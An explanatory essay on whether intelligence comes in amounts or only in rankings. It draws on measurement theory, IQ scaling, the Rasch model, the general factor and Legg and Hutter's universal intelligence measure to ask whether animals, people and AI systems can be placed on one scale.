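# Is intelligence a matter of degree or of kind, and why are minds far from one's own hard to understand and judge?

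## What is being asked about intelligence?

Intelligence, or smartness, is the ability to solve a wide range of problems. People rank one another by it, psychologists test for it, and researchers apply the word to animals and computer programs as well as to people. There are two long-running disputes about it. The first is about what makes one mind smarter than another. The smarter mind may have more of a single thing, as a taller person has more height, or it may have different abilities, which an observer can at best rank. The second is about why observers find minds far above their own hard to predict and judge, and why minds far below their own can be hard too. Answers to the second question depend partly on what one takes "smarter" to mean, so the definitions come first.

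No standard definition of intelligence exists. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and finds that most overlap. They treat intelligence as a property of an agent that interacts with its surroundings, and connect it to how well the agent achieves its goals and copes when goals and surroundings change. Legg and Hutter summarize it as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), emphasizes the range, because an intelligent agent can handle situations that nobody could wholly anticipate. A pocket calculator is better at long division than any human, but it isn't very intelligent because it can do almost nothing else. A plainer definition is "the ability to solve a wide range of problems", which doesn't specify how the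 agent solves them or whether it is conscious while doing so.

Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, proposes that one person is smarter than another if they can do more things, do the same things better, or some combination of the two. If Ann solves every problem that Ben solves and some others, she is smarter by this definition, however the problems are weighted. But if each solves some problems that the other can't, the order depends on how much each problem counts, which the definition doesn't specify. Vastola borrows a comparison from the physicist Max Tegmark, who imagined an "athletic quotient", a single number that would determine who wins gold in every Olympic sport. Such a number is implausible, even though some people are clearly more athletic than others.

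### The property and the score

A test score is evidence about intelligence, as a thermometer reading is evidence about a room's temperature, but not everyone has accepted that the score and the intelligence are different things. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. As Chen (2026) points out in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Boring thought this definition was narrow and expected later research to extend it. Chen gives good reasons for going beyond it. The definition implies that infants and people who cannot read have no intelligence, since they cannot take the test. A high score can also come from something other than the ability. For example, an AI system whose training data contained material close to the test may outscore a system that is better at everything else.

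Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what its makers want it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) raises the question of construct validity for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare AI language models, which are often meant to measure something as abstract as "reasoning". The psychologist Hans Eysenck had earlier distinguished three senses of intelligence, which Legg and Hutter include in their collection. He called the biological basis of mental ability intelligence A, its expression in everyday behaviour intelligence B, and performance on tests intelligence C. Arguments about whether intelligence comes in amounts are about A or B, but most of the numbers people cite in them measure C.

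### Classes, rankings and quantities

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose scheme Chen adopts, divided scientific concepts into those that classify things, those that compare them, and those that give them numerical values. The psychologist Joel Michell makes a related division among properties themselves. His standard example of a class is nationality. A Peruvian and a Norwegian differ in nationality, but neither has more of it. If a clerk gives countries code numbers, a larger number doesn't indicate more nationality.

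Mineral hardness is an example of a property that can be ranked. In 1812 the mineralogist Friedrich Mohs numbered ten minerals from 1 (talc) to 10 (diamond), ordered so that each scratches those below it. This is an ordinal scale, meaning that the numbers show which of two minerals is harder but not how much harder. Two other methods assign amounts to hardness, and so show the sizes of the differences that Mohs's numbers leave out. One uses a sclerometer, an instrument that measures hardness by scratching. The other, due to the geologist August Rosiwal, uses the volume of material removed by a scratch under a known load.

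| Mineral | Mohs number | Sclerometer value | Rosiwal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz | 8 | 200 | 175 |
| Corundum | 9 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Diamond | 10 | 1,500 | 140,000 |

Measured with a sclerometer, the step from 9 to 10 on the Mohs scale is five and a half times the step from 8 to 9, and diamond is nearly four times as hard as corundum, close to the figure in The Open University's *Hardness*. By Rosiwal's method, the last step is nearly 170 times the one before. Both methods give the same order and show the last step to be larger, but they give very different spacing because they measure different physical effects. It is not obvious that either effect is what "hardness" meant all along.

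Length is different because the lengths of two rods laid end to end add together, and a metre added to ten metres is the same amount as a metre added to a hundred. Michell (1997) holds that an attribute must have this kind of internal structure to be measurable, and he uses the word "quantity" only for attributes that have it. Ratios of length also don't depend on the unit, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is twice as long in centimetres.

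Temperature in degrees Celsius is measured on an interval scale, where equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in temperature but the zero is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the two temperatures are 140 and 86, so the ratio is no longer two. Equal differences stay equal, since the steps from 0 to 30 °C and from 30 to 60 °C are both 54 degrees Fahrenheit. A numerical statement is about the property only if it stays true under every relabelling that the scale permits. An ordinal scale permits any relabelling that keeps the order, so a geologist could number the hardness of topaz, corundum and diamond 8, 9 and 400 without saying anything false.

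Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, argues that some properties may have a real order whose steps differ in kind, so that nobody could compare the sizes of the steps even with perfect instruments. He calls such a property a heterogeneous order, and the possibility matters a good deal for minds. Prison security may be an example. Each prison in a series may be more secure than the last, but one step might come from a higher wall and the next from better-trained guards, and it makes little sense to ask which step is larger.

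This differs from having only an ordinal scale. Before thermometers, people had thermoscopes, which showed that one thing was hotter than another without giving degrees. Temperature turned out to be a quantity even though that early scale was only ordinal. Larroulet Philippi asks whether psychological scales could develop in the same way in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon, thought it ranked intelligences without measuring them.

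When Vastola calls intelligence a matter of degree, he means that no threshold separates intelligent things from unintelligent ones. That could be true whether intelligence is a quantity, like length, or a ranking, like prison security.

### How testers make an IQ score

An intelligence test is a set of questions, or items, of graded difficulty. *Binet's Error* explains that testers find an item's difficulty by counting how often people get it right. In modern tests, they group items into subtests and combine the results into one total. Chen compares this to the decathlon, which combines ten events. The comparison is apt because, in both cases, somebody has to decide how much each part counts.

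The total means little until testers compare it with other people's. They give the test to a large reference group, nowadays people of about the same age, and rank the total against the group's totals. Then they convert the rank to a score on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. The formula is IQ = 100 + 15z, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that matches the person's rank on a bell curve. Someone who does better than half the group gets 100, and someone who does better than 84 percent gets 115. A score of 130 is two standard deviations above the mean, and only about 2 percent of the group score higher.

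IQ scores rank people, but they don't show what percentage smarter one person is than another, because the scale's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. Someone with an IQ of 120 scores 20 percent higher than someone with an IQ of 100. If testers had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 633 and 500, a difference of 27 percent. With a mean of zero, the lower score would be zero and there would be no percentage to calculate. On every one of these scales, the higher scorer does better than about 91 percent of the reference group.

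IQ was once an actual quotient. Early testers divided a child's mental age, the age at which an average child does equally well, by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old scored 120, which meant that the child's mental age was 20 percent higher than their real age. This measure makes little sense for adults, since nobody knows what distinguishes the reasoning of an average 48-year-old from that of an average 40-year-old.

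Counting solved problems is also not a way to measure by what percentage one person is more intelligent than another, because the result depends on which problems are on the test. If one person solves 36 items and another solves 30, the first has solved 20 percent more. If the test had forty more easy items that both solved, the lead would shrink to under 9 percent, though neither person had changed.

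The differences between scores are nearly as doubtful as the ratios. The step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 115 to 130 because testers fit people's ranks to a curve that makes the steps equal. One could also rank a thousand minerals by scratching them against each other, fit the ranks to a bell curve, and assign "hardness quotients" with a mean of 100. These numbers would look like measurements but contain no information beyond the ranking. Some psychometricians, the specialists in mental testing, claim to find equal steps another way, from the pattern of right and wrong answers to individual test questions. The IQ conversion by itself doesn't support that claim.

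An IQ score also depends on the reference group. Raw performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade through the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so testers have had to renew their norms. At that rate, a performance that earned 100 against one set of norms would earn about 85 against norms made fifty years later. Chen adds that the curve comes from human test-takers, and that a rise from 50 to 55 might look trivial on the human scale but be a major improvement for an AI system.

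IQ is still useful. Scores correlate with school achievement, and people who do well on one subtest tend to do well on quite different ones, which is the main reason to think there is something general to measure. A ranking can predict a great deal, but it cannot justify saying that one person is "twice as smart" as another, or that a machine is as far above humans as humans are above mice, unless someone first shows that the distances between ranks are meaningful.

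### What an observer can do with another mind

A woman seeing a specialist about joint pain might try to predict, before the appointment, what he will prescribe. When he explains his diagnosis, she might follow his reasoning, seeing why her blood result and pattern of swelling together point to one disease and away from another. She might also check whether the diagnosis is right.

People use the word "understand" for all three tasks, but success at one does not guarantee success at the others. She may predict the prescription because she has heard that he starts nearly everyone on the same drug, without knowing why he does. She may easily follow an explanation that she would never have come up with. If a later scan shows whether he was right, she may be able to check his conclusion without following his reasoning. And she can follow every step and still miss a mistake, because it lies in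 a fact about the blood test that she did not know to question.

Usually she does none of the three and just takes the tablets. She trusts the specialist, which means she relies on his mind without having predicted it, followed it or checked its work. Trust can be reasonable. She may know that he has a licence and a good record, and that a second doctor agreed with him. But these are reasons to believe the doctor, and they would be the same if he had diagnosed something else.

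The specialist can also have trouble understanding her. He may not foresee which of his instructions she will misread, because he no longer remembers what it was like not to know the word on the label. The ability gap is the difference in ability between an observer and the mind observed, and the observer can be the more able or the less able of the two.

The example is limited because this patient and this doctor differ mostly in training. The patient may well be the smarter of the two, and with enough years at medical school she could do all three tasks herself.

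### Why the two disputes bear on each other

Whether something like medical school is always available depends on whether minds differ in intelligence by degree or in kind. If a smarter mind only has more of what the observer has, time and help might close the gap. A slow reasoner with paper, a patient teacher and a free month can work through an argument that a quick one understands in an afternoon. If the smarter mind has abilities that the observer lacks altogether, extra time may not help. Some philosophers go further and hold that a kind of mind can be built in a way that permanently prevents it from grasping certain truths, a claim known as cognitive closure.

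The "might" in the first case is important because an amount can also be too large for an observer to measure. Michell recounts Euclid's test, by which two lengths are of the same kind if the smaller can be multiplied until it exceeds the larger. The lengths of a shoe and a room pass this test. A shoe's length and a light-year also pass, so they differ only in amount, but a person laying down one shoe-length every second would need about a billion years to cover a light-year.

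Reasoning has the same problem. If an argument has a billion steps, each simple enough for a child, a reader who gets through one step a second for eight hours a day will need about 95 years to finish it. Mistakes also accumulate. A reader who judges each step correctly 99.9 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand steps without a mistake, and about a one in 22,000 chance of getting through ten thousand. Shortcuts, helpers and machines change these figures, sometimes enormously. But a patient who must decide about an operation by the evening can use only the help available by then, even if she could understand the case given several months.

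Even if another mind differed in kind from an observer's, the observer could still understand or judge it in some ways. For example, someone born without a sense of smell will never know how a gas leak smells to other people, but he can use a meter to check a neighbour's claim that there is one.

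## Is intelligence a quantity?

When Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their intelligence scale in 1905, they wrote that, properly speaking, it did not measure intelligence. We can measure surfaces because we can lay one on top of another, but we can't do that with intellectual qualities. They wrote that the scale produced "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, the American psychologist who turned their scale into the Stanford–Binet test, underlined this phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it. Michell, who tells the story, thinks the phrase had a precise meaning and that Binet was right.

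Binet wasn't much troubled by the point. He added that for practical purposes the ranking was "equivalent to a measure", and later psychologists mostly dropped the qualification. This became easier after 1946, when the psychologist S. S. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Under that definition, giving countries code numbers counts as measuring nationality. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, looked up the term in 44 books in a university's psychology library and found some version of Stevens's definition in 39 of them. Michell argues that a science of measurement must find out whether a property is a quantity and then build an instrument to measure it, and that psychologists did the second without doing the first.

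### Harder questions need different abilities

Michell's case for taking Binet at his word starts from the requirement that differences in a quantity, like differences in length, vary only in amount. An arithmetic test might have three questions, each harder than the last: 7 + 5; 46 − 18, for which the usual method requires borrowing from the tens column; and 2/3 + 1/4, for which a pupil needs a common denominator. A pupil who can do the third can usually do the other two. But borrowing and finding common denominators are different pieces of knowledge, and it is hard to see what would make one a larger step than the other. Michell holds that items in ability tests generally become harder because they demand different knowledge, skills and strategies, so the ability that a test ranks is a heterogeneous order.

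Michell argues that psychologists couldn't compare the steps even if they understood them better. His example is a series of concepts from Immanuel Kant: human, primate, mammal, vertebrate, animal. The series has a real order, because being human includes being a primate, and being a primate includes being a mammal. But what separates humans from other primates neither includes nor is included in what separates primates from other mammals, so the relation that orders the concepts doesn't order the steps between them. A biologist could count the years since each group branched off, but that would measure time rather than the steps themselves.

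Michell has also applied the argument to a scale of how independently old people live, which Larroulet Philippi examines at length. The scale lists twelve activities that people tend to lose the ability to do in a certain order, including climbing stairs, bathing and dressing. Someone who can do everything her neighbour can do, and can also climb stairs, is the more independent of the two. But Michell does not think that climbing stairs and bathing are amounts of a single thing called independence.

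Larroulet Philippi raises two objections to Michell's account that bear on intelligence. One is that if an ability is only a set of things a person can do, many people can't be ranked. Suppose one pupil can borrow in subtraction but can't add fractions, and another can add fractions but never learned to borrow. Neither pupil's set contains the other's, so neither has more arithmetical ability, and they aren't equal either. Michell wanted to show that abilities are ordered without being quantities, but his account seems to leave them without a complete order.

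The more serious objection is that many psychologists use "ability" to mean whatever explains why a person can do certain things, rather than the set of things she can do. The skills might then differ in kind while their cause differs only in amount, just as an athlete's lung capacity, which is a volume, helps with swimming, rowing and hill running. Michell's argument about test items doesn't rule this out. I think the main disagreement between Michell and these psychologists is first about what "ability" refers to, and only then about evidence.

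Larroulet Philippi grants that positing a quantity is not evidence that it exists. His example of positing one properly is earthquake magnitude. Seismologists used to grade earthquakes by a mixture of effects, such as public alarm, fallen plaster and cracks in the ground, much as intelligence tests combine different tasks. In 1935 Charles Richter posited that a single quantity, magnitude, determined the size of the trace on one kind of seismometer, after correcting for distance. He could check this, because readings from different places should then give the same magnitude for the same earthquake.

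### The Rasch model

The best-known attempt to do something similar for mental tests is the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives the chance that a person answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and ability and difficulty are numbers on the same scale. If an item has a difficulty of 1, a person whose ability is also 1 has an even chance of answering correctly, since the difference is zero and P = 1/(1 + 1). For a person with an ability of 2, the difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or 73 percent. An ability of 3 gives 88 percent, and an ability of 0 gives 27 percent.

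In the Rasch model, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2.72, whatever the item, although it doesn't always add the same amount to the chance of success. If the model holds, a comparison between two people doesn't depend on which items they answer. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, present this as the model's great attraction. A simple count of solved items lacks this property, since adding easy items to a test shrinks the better person's percentage lead.

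Even a perfect fit would not fully determine the numbers. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, writes the model in a second form, P = A/(A + D), where A is e raised to the power of the ability and D is e raised to the power of the difficulty. Both forms give the same chance for every person and every item. But abilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the original scale become about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new one, so two equal steps become steps of 4.7 and 12.7. If one person's odds are 2.72 times another's on every item, that is true on both scales, but she is "2.72 times as able" only on the second.

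### What a good fit shows

Michell argued in 2000 that psychometrics was "pathological science", because its practitioners assumed that mental attributes were quantities and hid that they had never tested this. In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) accept much of this criticism for the older theory of tests, which treats each score as a true score plus error and which almost no data could contradict. They reject it for item response models, which include the Rasch model, because these models predict patterns of right and wrong answers and researchers often discard them when the predictions fail.

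Borsboom and Mellenbergh admit that such a test never tests the assumption of quantity alone. It also tests whether the items all depend on one ability and whether the curve relating ability to success has the right shape. If the model fails, any of these assumptions could be false. They consider this normal, since scientists in every field test hypotheses in groups.

In his reply, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell (2004) says that researchers can still single out one hypothesis if they are willing to take the others as settled. He checked six textbooks on these models, and none listed "the attribute is not a quantity" among the possible reasons for a poor fit. He also argues that a good fit proves little. He had once written a set of attitude statements whose meanings had only a rank order, and people's responses fitted an item response model almost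 perfectly, even though that model made no allowance for error. Test makers also routinely drop items that fit badly, which makes a good fit easier to get.

Michell's most interesting argument is that testers who use the Rasch model would lose their measurements if they removed all the error from their observations. On a test where nobody was ever careless or lucky, each person would pass every item up to a certain difficulty and fail every harder one, a pattern known as a Guttman scale. The results would rank people and items but give no distances between them, since a person who just manages an item and a person who finds it trivial would both pass. The Rasch model gets its distances from how often people slip or succeed unexpectedly. Michell compares this to an astronomer who can see planets around a star only when haze obscures the view, and who ought to suspect that the planets are an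 effect of the haze.

The comparison doesn't settle the matter. If two sacks of flour are nearly equal in weight, a shaky pan balance will sometimes tip the wrong way, and how often it does so is a clue to the difference in weight. Without standard weights, a perfect balance would show only which sack is heavier. Error is informative here, yet weight is still a quantity. But other reasons show that weight is a quantity, and Michell concludes that other reasons are needed for ability too.

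### Looking for quantity in a table of answers

We can measure length by laying rods end to end and comparing them with another rod, but we can't combine two people's abilities and compare the result with a third person's. For a long time it therefore seemed that psychologists could do no better than rank abilities. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey published the theory of conjoint measurement, which avoids this problem. It applies when two things jointly affect a result, as a person's ability and a test question's easiness affect the chance of a correct answer. A researcher can compare differences in ability with differences in easiness by seeing how much easiness makes up for a lack of ability.

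The table gives invented chances of success, in percent, for three people on two tests. Ruth is the most able and Lena the least.

| | Test 1: hard item | Test 1: medium item | Test 1: easy item | Test 2: hard item | Test 2: medium item | Test 2: easy item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 8 | 27 | 62 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Omar | 18 | 50 | 82 | 25 | 50 | 80 |
| Ruth | 38 | 73 | 92 | 60 | 70 | 90 |

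On both tests, Ruth beats Omar and Omar beats Lena on every item, and everyone does better on easier items. Again on both tests, Lena does better on the medium item than Omar does on the hard one, so moving from hard to medium more than makes up for Omar's lead over Lena. Omar does better on the easy item than Ruth does on the medium one, so moving from medium to easy more than makes up for Ruth's lead over Omar. If these leads and moves are amounts, they add up, so moving from hard to easy must more than make up for Ruth's lead over Lena.

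In symbols, where each name stands for an ability and each item for its easiness:

Lena + medium > Omar + hard

Omar + easy > Ruth + medium

If we add the two lines and remove Omar and medium, which appear on both sides, we get Lena + easy > Ruth + hard. This is the double cancellation condition. Test 1, whose figures come from the Rasch formula, satisfies it because 62 is more than 38. Test 2 violates it because 40 is less than 60. No amounts assigned to these people and items could produce Test 2's results, and stretching or squeezing the percentages wouldn't help, because the argument uses only their order.

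Satisfying the condition doesn't prove that ability is a quantity, because larger tables have to satisfy further conditions of the same type, with more terms to cancel. Michell (2008) also points out that many comparisons in a table are useless for this purpose. For example, Ruth will do better on an easy item than Lena on a hard one even if ability is only a ranking. The informative comparisons are between a more able person on a harder item and a less able person on an easier one.

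### Tests on real answers

Real data are harder to work with, because nobody can observe a person's chance of success on an item. She answers it once, and if asked again she may remember it. Perline and colleagues dealt with this by grouping people with the same total score and counting how many in each group passed each item. One of their data sets came from the records of 490 released prisoners and didn't concern mental ability. Its nine "items" were facts such as having finished twelfth grade, not having been convicted of car theft, and being 18 or older when first committed to custody.

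The Rasch model fitted these records well overall, but the items' order of difficulty changed with people's total scores, which supports Michell's doubts about how much a good fit proves. In the same table, 51 percent of people with a total score of 2 passed the car-theft item and 21 percent passed the age item. Among those with a score of 6, the figures were 77 and 97 percent. This reversal cannot happen if each item has a single fixed difficulty. When Perline and colleagues tested for this kind of instability, six of the nine items failed.

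For ability tests, Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved a statistical method that estimates the chances of success while forcing them to obey the conditions of conjoint measurement, which helps separate real violations from chance results of a limited sample. He tried it on simulated answers, then applied it to a reading assessment designed to have equal intervals. His doctoral dissertation of the same title, Domingue (2012), reports that a scale previously thought to satisfy the conditions failed them under the improved method. In the dissertation's simulations of how people use scores to compare schools and teaching programmes, wrongly assuming an equal-interval scale caused small distortions.

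Passing such a test means little if the sample is small. A recent preprint, *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, reports simulations in which the method often missed violations with 250 test-takers but detected them fairly consistently with 1,000.

Failing the test isn't conclusive either. Borsboom and Mellenbergh describe an item that leads some of the cleverest people to look for a more complicated answer than the tester intended. Such an item could be harder than another for very able people and easier for everyone else, and the table would then violate the conditions even if intelligence were a quantity. Graves (2003), in *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, adds that any mental test will show violations given enough data, since no answer depends on exactly one trait. He suggests accepting a limited misfit, as engineers use Newton's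 mechanics to build bridges although precise enough observations contradict it.

The comparison with Newton is generous to psychology. Newton's theory predicts where a planet will be next year, with small and well-understood errors, while psychologists have no theory as detailed about what one more unit of intelligence would consist of. A few have made a start. Larroulet Philippi cites the Lexile programme for reading, which calculates a text's difficulty from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. Researchers can then check whether a reader gets the same score from easy and difficult texts, much as Richter could check one seismometer against another. He doesn't claim that the programme has succeeded, and he considers such work rare.

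### The general factor

Intelligence also covers a wider range of problems than reading does. Anyone who calls intelligence a quantity has to say what it is a quantity of, and the usual answer is the general factor, or g. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers have found the same pattern in almost every collection of mental tests. For example, people with large vocabularies are, on average, better at mental arithmetic and at puzzles with rotated shapes.

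Spearman's explanation was that one general ability, which he called g, contributes to every task, along with an ability specific to that task. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relationship. If two tests each correlate with g at 0.686, and nothing else connects them, they correlate with each other at 0.686 × 0.686, or about 0.47.

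The same figure can arise without any general ability. Han van der Maas and colleagues showed this in 2006 with a model in which separate abilities help each other to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary learns more from an arithmetic lesson, for instance, and a child who is good at arithmetic gets more out of a science book, which in turn teaches her new words. In a version with only two abilities, suppose that each one ends up at its own natural level plus a quarter of the other:

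vocabulary = V + 0.25 × arithmetic

arithmetic = A + 0.25 × vocabulary

V and A are the levels that the two abilities would reach separately. Solving the equations shows that vocabulary is proportional to V + 0.25A, and arithmetic to A + 0.25V. If V and A vary equally among children and are unrelated, the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic is (2 × 0.25)/(1 + 0.25²), which is again 0.47. When many abilities all help each other equally, every pair has the same correlation, and a single factor accounts for the correlations perfectly even though the model contains no such factor.

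The correlations are therefore solid evidence that scores on different tests go together, but weak evidence about why. If abilities reinforce each other, teaching a child one of them should eventually improve the rest, whereas in Spearman's account extra vocabulary lessons needn't affect g at all. Both explanations could be partly right. Michell notes that nobody knows whether any general property of people's thinking contributes to performance on all intellectual tasks.

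Even if the correlations between test scores had a single cause, that cause would not have to be a quantity. Spearman assumed that general ability came in amounts, and psychologists make the same assumption when they use statistical methods to estimate g. But positive correlations would also appear if researchers replaced every score with a rank. If the reinforcement model is right, intelligence may not be an amount of any single thing, and a total score would depend on how much weight the tester gave to each ability.

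### Ice, water and steam

Intelligence could still be a quantity even if people at different levels think in different ways. Michell himself points out that temperature is a quantity, although raising it turns ice to water and water to steam, which differ in kind. These changes in kind belong to the water and depend on other properties besides temperature, since other substances melt and boil at different temperatures.

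This example also raises a difficulty for Michell's own argument. The pupil who learns to find common denominators may resemble ice that has melted, with a smooth increase in something else underlying the visible change in kind. Michell would reply that physicists can identify the underlying quantity. They connect temperature to a body's internal energy, and their laws hold across the whole range. Psychologists can observe the changes in kind, but they have no agreed account of what underlies them. That is a good reason to treat intelligence as a ranking for now, though it doesn't prove that it will always be one. Medieval followers of Aristotle had what looked like a strong case against measuring heat, since putting two warm bodies together doesn't make a hotter one, as joining two lengths makes a longer one.

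Test scores would keep much of their practical use even if they only ranked people and did not measure an amount of intelligence. A university that admits its hundred highest scorers needs only the ranking, as does a doctor checking whether a patient now scores below 98 percent of people her age.

Comparisons of gains and averages are harder to justify. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) discusses judging schools and teachers by how much their pupils' scores rise, which requires a point to mean the same amount of learning everywhere on the scale. Suppose one class goes from 20 to 30 and another from 50 to 58. The first class has gained more, by 10 points to 8. But if only the order of the scores is meaningful, a tester could just as well relabel 58 as 65 and leave the other three scores alone. The second class would then have gained more, by 15 points to 10, even though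 the pupils' answers are the same. Claims that a gap between two groups has halved, or that a programme helps weak pupils more than strong ones, have the same weakness unless the result holds under every relabelling that keeps the order.

Michell thinks teachers would lose less than they fear, because a description of what a pupil can do is often more useful than a number. If the steps of an ability differ in kind, a lesson that helps a pupil up one step may not help a pupil on the next. A teacher who knows that a pupil can borrow from the tens column but can't find a common denominator knows what to teach next, which she wouldn't learn from a score of 20 out of 30.

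## Can one scale cover animals, people and machines?

Arguments about IQ mostly concern people, who can at least attempt the same questions. A scale that also covered squirrels and computer programs would have to combine abilities that people, animals and machines have in very different proportions. It would also have to stay accurate over much wider gaps than those between people.

### Adding up different abilities

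Suppose A scores 90 on one task and 40 on another, while B scores 60 on both. If the tasks count equally, A leads with an average of 65 to B's 60. If the second task counts double, A's average falls to about 57 and B leads. A is ahead whenever the first task has more than 40 percent of the weight. The result also depends on how the tester combines the scores. Multiplying the two scores gives A and B 3,600 each, and comparing only their lower scores puts B ahead.

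If C scores 95 and 70, C beats both A and B on each task, so the weights don't matter. Mathematicians say C dominates the other two. An order that ranks some pairs but leaves others, like A and B, unranked is called a partial order.

As the number of tasks grows, it becomes rare for one test-taker to beat another on all of them, unless the abilities go together. If scores on different tasks were unrelated, one member of a pair would beat the other on both tasks half the time if there were two tasks, but on all ten only once in 512 pairs if there were ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so many pairs of people are easier to rank than this calculation suggests. The mix of abilities varies more across species. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, challenges anyone to rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and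 a gorilla by intelligence. He says a squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human, although its mind is dim compared to ours in other ways.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no list of tasks and weights is the right one. One reasonable scheme might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but someone could always devise another, about as plausible, that gives a very different figure. They add that people's lists tend to favour what people do well. Few testers would think to include detecting electric fields in water or navigating the deep sea.

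### Including every problem

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing a list of problems by including all of them. The formula in *Universal Intelligence* is:

Υ(agent) = Σ 2^−K(environment) × V(agent, environment)

Υ (upsilon) stands for the agent's universal intelligence, and Σ sums the terms for every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment can be a game, a maze or a job, as long as it gives rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which never exceeds 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.

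The factor 2^−K gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits counts for 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits counts for about one-millionth. Legg and Hutter defend this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers (for k = 1 to 4), but its next value is 58. Because simple environments count for more, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average.

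The results often look sensible. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would earn high rewards at chess, but chess is only one environment, and describing its rules takes a fairly long program. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. The basic program would be hopeless at chess but would learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

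Not everyone accepts the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for this definition. Preferring simple explanations may be a good way to guess, but it's less clear why success at complicated problems should count for so little. Surgery, for example, takes longer to describe than noughts and crosses, but that doesn't make it less important. Another problem is that nobody can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a usable test from the definition.

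The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem, because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Changing machines adds at most the length of a translator program that lets one machine run another's programs. Legg and Hutter therefore thought the choice a minor matter, but a translator only 20 bits long can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

An agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any computer program, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score as close as you like to the maximum. In one of their examples, a single environment has 99.9 percent of the weight, and the agent's first action there brings either full reward forever or none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001,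 depending on that one action. Even AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined to get the top score, can score near the bottom if the test uses a different reference machine from AIXI's own.

Dropping the weights and looking only for dominance doesn't help, because Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads to that situation and then gives rewards forever after one choice and never after the other. A chess grandmaster doesn't dominate a thermostat, because in some conceivable environment only agents that switch the heating on at 18 degrees are rewarded.

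Leike and Hutter regard the machines that produce the worst results as unnatural, but they know of no successful way to pick out a natural one. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. People who call someone "smarter" have in mind problems that actually come up, not worlds built to reward thermostats, and a grandmaster does better than a thermostat at nearly all of those problems. But then people's interests determine the list of problems, which is what Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

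### Does "smarter than humans" need a number?

Kelly concludes that there is no ladder of intelligence, so it is meaningless to call a machine "smarter than humans". He compares minds with bodies. After two hundred years of industry, machines can run faster than a person, lift more and cut more precisely, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. He expects AI systems to surpass people in many dimensions but remain worse in others.

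The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, offers a reason to expect such mixtures. His "iron law" is that whatever program makes a mind good at one thing makes it bad at others. A fear of falling usually keeps people safe, but it interfered with Tooby's climb to safety when he was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra. He thinks evolution built the human mind by bundling many specialised programs, so that some make up for the weaknesses of others. As the bundle grows, the mind's weak areas shrink but never disappear. This leaves some room for ranking minds, since one whose weak areas have shrunk is a good candidate for the smarter one.

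Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", one that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few humans would make. They warn against judging it by a single test, because a high IQ score doesn't show that an AI system has the broad abilities that often accompany such a score in people. A ridiculous mistake doesn't prove low intelligence either, since people fall for optical illusions, and doing so might look just as ridiculous to a mind that didn't.

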